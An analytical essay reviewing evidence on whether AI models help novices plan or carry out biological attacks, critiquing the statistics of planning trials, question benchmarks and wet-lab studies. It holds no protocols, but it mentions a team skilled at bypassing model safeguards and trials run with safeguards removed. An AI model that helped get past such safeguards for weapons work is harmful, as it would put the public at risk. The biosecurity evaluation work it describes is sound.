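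Readers need to know what the comparison group had to work with, whatever the study's design. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines in AI testing should be more rigorous and transparent, and offer a checklist for reporting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, how much time they had, which tools they could use and what they were paid for doing well.

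## Trials of written plans and test questions against internet search

RAND published most of these details for its trial of attack planning, which tested language models available in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. No team could use printed books, the dark web or non-English sources. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND aimed to give each team one strategist, one person who knew biology and one who knew language models, so the teams weren't novices.

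Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and scored it again. RAND multiplied the biology score by the operations score and took the square root, so a plan had to be good at both to score well overall. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under a simple average.

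Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (a p-value of 0.64). All 12 plans fell well short of the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

The teams' comments mostly fit the availability argument. One team said that its model "just saves time" and seemed to contain only what was already in the literature. Another went back to Google because its model was unhelpful. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models' troubling answers generally matched information readily available on the internet. But one of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards rather than the information it contained.

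### What an insignificant result leaves open

Mouton and colleagues also concluded that the models of the day could not help plan a biological attack. The scores can't support such a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect, calculated from the scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points, which the trial could not rule out, would be nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was about 1.4 points or more.

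The trial was this imprecise because the teams differed so much from one another. Only four teams set the internet-only baseline, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. RAND also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two that knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, had the highest score of all, 5.24, but fewer experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from its chat logs, the team's biology score appears to have come from careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. Because these three teams differed by as much as four points when all had a model, it is hard to learn much from the 0.22-point difference between teams with and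 without one.

RAND suggested other reasons a real effect might not have shown up. The researchers may have been poor stand-ins for attackers, or the study's design may have kept anyone from developing a workable plan.

OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, was larger, with 100 participants. Some had GPT-4 and others had only the internet. People with the model scored slightly higher, but the gains weren't statistically significant. If OpenAI split its participants evenly, a gain would have had to lift the average participant above about 70% of the internet-only group for a simple comparison of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

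To show that a model adds nothing important, researchers must decide how large a gain would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. Neither trial did this. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating findings like RAND's as conclusive and suggested using them mainly to design better studies.

### Anthropic's planning trial

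In Anthropic's 2025 trial of its Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that people with Claude scored much higher and that their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail.

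Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic defined its multiples relative to an internet baseline of 25%. If the control group, which had only the internet, scored about 25%, people with Sonnet 4 scored about 43% and people with Opus 4 about 63%. Opus 4 would then have closed about half the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

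Epoch AI found Anthropic's risk threshold confusing. Anthropic considered an uplift of 5 times to be a sign of significant additional risk, but 5 times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan would be only a fourfold improvement, and no model could reach the threshold. The threshold would make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic did not specify the range. It would therefore be a mistake to see an uplift of 2.53 times as comfortably below the threshold.

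The trial may also have been too small to measure the effect precisely. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* criticises earlier uplift studies, in a passage that discusses Anthropic's, for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial with ten people in each of two groups can reliably detect only very large effects, and can estimate their size only roughly. A result of 2.53 times from a trial that small would be reasonable evidence that the model helped, but would not reliably show whether it helped 1.5, 2.5 or 4 times as much as the internet.

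The rubric isn't public either, so outsiders can't judge what the experts were rewarding. Epoch AI writes that it can do little more than take the companies' word for such results. It worries that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, since a concerning result creates extra work for them. This incentive is a reason to be more suspicious of a developer that reports no uplift than of one that reports a lot. Anthropic's result was inconvenient for the company because it helped lead to stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

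Newer models are the obvious explanation for why Anthropic's result differed from RAND's, but the trials also differed in other ways. Anthropic removed the safeguards that had frustrated some of RAND's teams. It also gave participants two days instead of seven weeks, and a short deadline can exaggerate the benefit of AI.

### A larger trial in 2026

Not every later planning trial has produced a clear result, even with better models. In Amazon's trial of a pre-release model, for example, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. The biology participants had all passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but none had finished a major or minor in one. The model was available from the start to 49 of them, while 45 planned without it. Another 45 planned without it and then revised their plans with it the next day. Participants played a lone attacker with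 $7,500. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate scored each plan.

These groups are much larger than RAND's, so the result deserves more weight. But the 10-point threshold for material uplift was very hard to reach on some measures. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, biological plans made with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. On that estimate the gain could be at most 2.6 points, so the model could have tripled the chance of mass casualties without reaching the threshold. It could still have reached the threshold on another measure, such as technical accuracy, but it did not.

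The test also required a gain in both new and revised plans. But for at least one of the trial's four weapon types, Gupta and colleagues found that the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans. A model that helped beginners get started but made finished plans worse would fail the test, although a real attacker could choose to use it only for starting plans.

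Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% of the biology cases, but the plans did not improve meaningfully. As in the Oxford medical trial, there was a considerable gap between what the model could tell people and what they managed to do with it.

Amazon's and Anthropic's results are compatible. The companies tested different models, and Anthropic's participants planned how to acquire a weapon, while Amazon's had to plan the whole attack, through to the weapon's release. An AI could considerably improve the acquisition part of a plan without much changing experts' opinion of the whole.

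### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of questions

An attack plan has no answer key, so all of these trials depended on experts' opinions of whether the plans would work. Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing for AI models, and SecureBio avoided much of this problem in a study published in February 2026. They gave novices hard biology questions from eight test sets, most of which had known answers.

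*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes two cohorts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between having AI and not having it from task to task, so the study partly compared each person's results with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this cohort to have AI or not, and most did only one task.

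Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The internet-only participants could search as they liked but had to use Google's tab that leaves out AI answers. They had up to an hour and a half for most of the multiple-answer questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, everyone recorded a best guess and how confident they were in it.

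People with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The average scores on four of the tasks show how much the benefit varied:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

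On another coding task nobody in either group scored anything, which is a clear floor effect.

The ten people in the smaller cohort produced roughly 400 answers, but answers from the same person are not independent. If two or three of the ten were unusually good at using chatbots, they would affect the results on all six sets. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so biology novices who had rarely used a chatbot might have gained less.

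### Where the figure of 4.16 comes from

The study's headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it. However, it also reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.4.

The explanation is almost certainly that 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. The paper gives no formula for it, but describes the range around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as a confidence interval for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Someone who succeeds 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Someone who succeeds 17% of the time has odds of 17 to 83, or about 0.205. With p0 as the internet-only success rate and p1 as the rate with AI, the odds ratio is

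[p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

The odds ratio for rates of 5% and 17% is 3.9. Rounding can explain the remaining difference. For example, if the exact rates were 4.8% and 17.3%, the odds ratio would be 4.15 and the ratio of success rates would be 3.6.

Odds ratios are a standard way to analyse right and wrong answers, but readers who mistake them for ratios of success rates will overestimate the change. The overestimate is modest here because both rates are low. If novices had started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

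If novices get 5% of answers right using only the internet, the confidence interval corresponds to between 12% and 27% right with AI. Even the low end would more than double the number of correct answers, but novices would still be wrong nearly three times out of four at the high end. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter essay written with the help of AI, fairly criticizes the headline figure for hiding how low these scores are.

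### Questions that a search engine was not meant to answer

The internet-only group scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, not much better than blind guessing, after searching for up to an hour and a half per question. More time did not seem to help much, since internet-only scores hardly changed between the half-hourly guesses, while scores with AI improved on most of the question sets.

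Some participants could find relevant pages but couldn't use them. One wrote that "the resources available to me were far too complex for me to understand". This is direct evidence against the assumption that people who can find public information can also put it together.

Epoch AI notes that the virology test's questions were meant to be impossible to find on the internet. That makes sense for a test of practical knowledge, but it partly explains why people with a search engine did so badly. The result shows that AI can help novices with questions chosen to be hard to look up, but not how common such questions are in a real project.

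The Long-Form Virology result supports sceptics more than any other in the study. The researchers gave participants the main published paper on the subject at the start, so the task was to interpret a source instead of finding one. People without AI did slightly better than people with it, although the difference was not significant. This was the longest task and it showed no advantage for AI, although Scale AI claims in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks.

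One interpretation is that AI mostly helps novices find the right source, and that its advantage disappears once they have it. The dispute would then narrow to whether a would-be attacker could find the right paper without AI, and how long that would take. But the evidence for this is thin. Only about 15 people did the task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Results also varied between its six parts, with the AI group clearly ahead on one and behind on three.

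### Experts, and models working alone

Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. They averaged 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The comparison somewhat favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. Some experts might have overtaken them with another hour. Still, it is surprising that people with degrees in subjects like English came close to the experts. The comparison with the internet-only group, which had the same time limits, suggests that extra time was not the main reason they did so well.

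Models alone usually scored higher than novices who used AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Many participants asked the models for direct answers, but they also checked those answers, compared models that disagreed and sometimes chose the wrong one. The researchers report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. This complicates the use of test questions to measure uplift. If the best strategy is to paste in the question and copy the answer, the trial mostly measures how good the model is at the test and how little the person interferes. A real project isn't a list of well-written questions, so the person would contribute more, which could help or hurt.

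The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended tasks. But they stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online. That or the small number of questions, 18, could also explain the difference.

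The study also bears on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that people who need a model's help can't tell when it is wrong. When participants were 100% confident in an answer, their accuracy averaged about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. AI made novices somewhat better judges of their own answers, but they were still wrong more than half the time when they felt certain.

The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. *Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger the safeguards. The study gives this argument some support, because when the researchers ran four models without participants on Long-Form Virology, the task that most resembled dangerous work, two of them refused most or all of the requests. In addition, the 89.6%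 figure comes from an analysis of participants' notes, and participants might not have mentioned a refusal if they quickly found another model.

### How far written tasks bear on real capability

Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies were testing their models for biological risk in June 2025. Anthropic had described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI found no published tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini were broadly as capable as each other, but companies rarely run one another's private tests, so nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

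The analysis argues that test questions are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about a procedure is unlikely to be much help to someone attempting it, but one that answers them well may still be little help, because real work involves complications that the questions leave out. In one set, for example, the writers inserted errors into published laboratory instructions and asked models to find them. An attacker could read the correct instructions, so it isn't clear what a high score means for risk.

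Planning trials come closer to the real problem because participants have to decide what to ask. But their results are expert predictions, which nobody can check by carrying out the plans. An AI may also make a plan look better than it is. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Graders who aren't told which plans involved AI might still guess from the style, or give credit for details the participant doesn't understand. A rubric that awards points for specific facts would reduce this problem, which is one reason it matters that companies keep their rubrics private.

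Epoch AI accepts that publishing a full rubric could reveal dangerous details, but says companies also leave out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. A trusted outside group could check the rubric without publishing it.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI considers two objections that can't be settled with written tests. The first is that an attacker needs physical skills that people learn by doing. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate this one, because virologists do not single out a lack of such skills as a much bigger obstacle than the others. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without anyone noticing. A written plan might cover how to get access to one, but getting access is much harder than planning it. People who worry about AI reply that many people already work in such laboratories.

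Epoch AI concluded that the tests of the time did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made it plausible enough for Anthropic to take precautions. The Scale AI and SecureBio results strengthen the case that AI gives novices better answers than a search engine does, but they do little to resolve Epoch AI's doubt because every task was done on a computer. Epoch AI thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do the physical work.

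## Trials in a real laboratory

The first such trials were very small. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well.

Because of this ceiling effect, the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps. It provides slightly better evidence about the role of skill, but still not much, because only eight people took part and the procedures were simple. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested.

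Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues ran a second pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three people in the o1 group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group. If the AI made no difference, the o1 group would still be at least this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time.

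The gap narrowed when people who had failed tried again. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, and the researchers confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but say the study was too small to establish it.

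While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Some volunteers also found its voice annoying or its questions distracting, and most ended up relying on its written instructions. The model used in the final version of the study seemed to avoid these problems, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. These problems weakened the case that an AI watching through a camera could replace a teacher, at least with the models of the time.

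Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended that future trials use a task that almost nobody in the internet-only group can complete, so that the AI group has room to show uplift. The next trial nearly met that condition and showed its drawback, which is that hardly anyone in the AI group may complete the task either.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that Active Site ran from late June to late August 2025. The 153 participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science, which means many knew some biology.

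An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI and 76 to have only the internet. Everyone then worked alone on five tasks:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, which meant joining pieces of DNA into a specified design
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

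The second, third and fourth tasks formed the core sequence, which represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out the whole process on one virus.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them safety but not technique. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

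The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Participants could read forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. Four people in this group later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

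The AI group could use the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. They received new models as the companies released them, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so both groups had the same training.

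The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main comparison in advance. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the study. That is a reason for some caution, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the blind judging and advance registration would have made it hard to bias the result.

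### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the results for each task, counting people who dropped out as failures.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
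| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The last row is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial did not find a difference, but it would have missed quite large ones, so it does not show that AI made no difference.

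The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This came from a one-sided test for improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would have given about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the control group. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one such result could easily be luck. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

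The AI group's lead in virus production is harder to interpret, because participants could attempt it only after succeeding at cell culture, and more of the AI group did. Of the participants who succeeded at cell culture, 26% with AI and 21% without produced the virus, a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 1.54.

It may seem odd that the AI group led in two of the three core tasks but not in the sequence as a whole. The explanation is cloning. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the cloning task. In the internet-only group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed the cloning. (The laboratory supplied the DNA for virus production, so people could do it without having finished the cloning.)

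### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. The model uses AI's effect on one task as a partial guide to its effect on the others, and it accounts for some participants being better than others at everything. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. If 12% of people would succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.4 means about 17% would succeed with it.

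This is probably the best single estimate of AI's effect on these novices. But the researchers added the analysis after the fact, and it relies on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. Dario Amodei has said that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. For laboratory tasks like these, the interval leaves a doubling possible but makes a tripling look unlikely.

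Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into steps, from start to completion. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. The exception was completing the cloning task. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a few able people can put their group ahead on several steps in a row. When the researchers allowed for this by modelling how far each person got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

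Some of the early steps were also easy. For one, participants only had to request materials for a task, whether or not they were the right ones. In the cloning task, people with AI made their first request sooner, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right materials.

### When almost everyone fails

From pilot sessions, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group finished, so the trial was far too small to reliably detect a smaller gap. If AI had raised the true completion rate to about 12%, the researchers would have had a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If it had raised the rate to about 17%, their chance would have been 73%.

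This floor effect hides differences in how far participants got, as well as differences in completion rates. The main result groups 144 of the 153 participants together as failures, from people who never began a task to people who were one small error away from finishing the last one. If AI moved someone from the first situation to the second, the main result would not change.

The results for individual steps partly fill this gap, but they fit two explanations. The AI group may have been on its way to success and run out of time. The sessions added up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. Alternatively, AI may have helped people reach an obstacle sooner but not get past it, in which case another two months would have made little difference. A longer trial could show which explanation is right.

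The trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and the cloning task was simpler than most real ones. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that people who completed the tasks could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project by themselves. The completion rates are therefore a poor guide to how many novices could make a virus, since they could be too high or too low, but they are more useful for comparing the two groups.

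The results surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, perhaps because they knew it best.

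The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, because the trial makes large uplift from 2025 models less likely but provides no evidence about most other possible causes of an outbreak.

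### YouTube and the limits of advice

Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This fits the argument that a good film can convey part of what a teacher would. The ranking may slightly understate how helpful AI was, though, because people could divide their votes among several chatbots, while YouTube was a single option.

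People in the AI group sent their chatbots an average of 23 messages a day and spent more time with AI than on any one website. But between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group was probably disappointed with the AI rather than with the work in general.

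Neither participants who used AI more nor those who uploaded more photographs were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which weakens this as evidence that AI didn't help. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Scoring one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, while having access to AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

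The transcripts show that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular pieces of DNA and other materials, and the models often got these wrong. So AI seems to have helped most with a task that depends on manual skill and least with one that begins with analysis on a computer, the reverse of what people who think skill is the obstacle would have expected.

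### Choosing the wrong parts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked more closely at the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They examined how participants chose pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them, which they had to do before any hands-on work. Participants who chose wrongly could not succeed, regardless of their lab skills.

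According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. That would put the success rate at the hands-on step at 12 out of 56, or 21%, and make a lack of laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore went through the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each person had actually used in their last attempt. The numbers were much lower:

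| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable combination, so success at the hands-on step may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. According to the table, 17 of the 65 people who failed never requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and 17 failed despite having made a workable choice. For this task, mistakes that better advice could have prevented stopped nearly twice as many people as the hands-on work did.

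Correct advice might have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to about 32%, well above the internet-only group's 18%. This estimate assumes that the 31 people who chose wrongly would instead have chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, which means about 13 more would have completed the task. It is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed at the hands-on step anyway.

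There are other reasons to treat 41% as a rough upper figure. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The researchers also chose what to examine after the trial, and they picked a decision they expected AI to help with. They classified people by their last attempt, so someone who started with the right pieces, failed because of clumsy technique and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly.

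The figures in the table also cover only the AI group. Researchers would need to review the internet-only group's notebooks in the same way to find out whether AI gave worse advice than people could find by searching. If that group made just as many wrong choices, the comparison between the groups would not change, and the reanalysis would mainly show that the task was hard to plan. The reanalysis does make it much less certain that the AI group failed at cloning because its members lacked manual skill.

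Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made, and handle poorly worded questions much better. The second improvement could matter more for novices, who often do not know what to ask. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

That prediction is sensible but unconfirmed. The tests show that a model can now give the right advice on a problem where its predecessors failed, but not that a novice would ask for the advice, follow it and then do the hands-on work correctly. In the Amazon planning trial, expert-level answers from a model did not lead to meaningfully better plans.

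### What the UK government's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on similar problems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit is very unlikely to be due to chance.

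Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* put this as "almost five times more likely", which mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, which is 2.7 times as many. The article also said that AISI had tested the ability in a real laboratory, but AISI describes a check on a selection of AI-written instructions, to confirm that its scoring system could identify workable ones. That check makes the scores more trustworthy than expert opinion alone, but the non-experts' task was still to write instructions.

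AISI's result fits well with the Active Site trial. For the same general kind of work, AI made a large difference when people had to write the instructions and no detectable difference when they had to complete the tasks. One would expect this pattern if carrying out a plan is harder than writing it. But the studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much harder it is.

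AISI's other tests also fit the reanalysis. AISI found that AI models released up to October 2025 could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to complete a DNA design from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. This weakness is similar to the one in the reanalysis, which a different team found with a different test in models from the same year.

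Transformer quotes AISI's finding from internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI. This is important if true of many novices, but it describes only what is possible, and uplift depends on how many people succeed with and without AI. Some novices in Active Site's trial also succeeded at hard tasks, and slightly more of those who completed the core sequence had worked without AI than with it. AISI has said it aims to publish more of its research on how AI use affects success in the laboratory.

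### What each side can claim

People who think AI adds little to a search engine can cite the only large laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on its main measure, even with the safety classifiers switched off. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, partly agrees, writing in his post for METR that the study suggests the risk from AI was lower than most experts had thought from test scores alone. But the trial's evidence for the availability argument is uncomfortable. Five beginners completed the core sequence using little more than Google and YouTube, so public information can take some novices a long way without a teacher.

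Several results lean toward the view that an assistant does more than a search engine, including the faster progress in cell culture and the pooled estimate. None is strong by itself, and they are not independent, because they come from the same 153 people. The better argument for this view is that the models often gave bad advice on cloning, the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet-only group, and newer models seem to give better advice.

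The argument from skill has the most mixed support. More than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory, materials and unlimited attempts. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which people usually learn from a mentor. Together with the reanalysis, this suggests that novices can teach themselves some of the tasks counted as "laboratory skill", and that some failures blamed on a lack of skill were failures of planning. None of these trials measured what AI does for people who already have laboratory training.

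Repeating the trial with current models would test these claims better than analysing the old one further, but by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. After seeing the 2025 figures, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasts came before SecureBio and RAND reported how many participants had been working with the wrong parts.

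## Whether help with some steps changes the risk of an attack

A laboratory trial measures how often people succeed at a few tasks. To get from there to the number of deaths to expect in a year, one has to multiply three quantities:

people who try × chance that each succeeds × deaths if one succeeds

Uplift is a change in the second of these. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues called for a detailed model of how better access to information affects the rest of the chain. Without such a model, people who disagree about AI often agree about the trials but make different assumptions about the rest of the chain.

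### Seven steps in a row

An attack requires many steps to go right in sequence. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera imagines seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. She concludes that the overall odds will remain extremely low even if a chatbot helps with some steps.

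| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all seven | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% | 1 |
| 90% at one step, 50% at the other six | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| 90% at three steps, 50% at the other four | 4.6% | 5.8 |
| 70% at every step | 8.2% | 10.5 |

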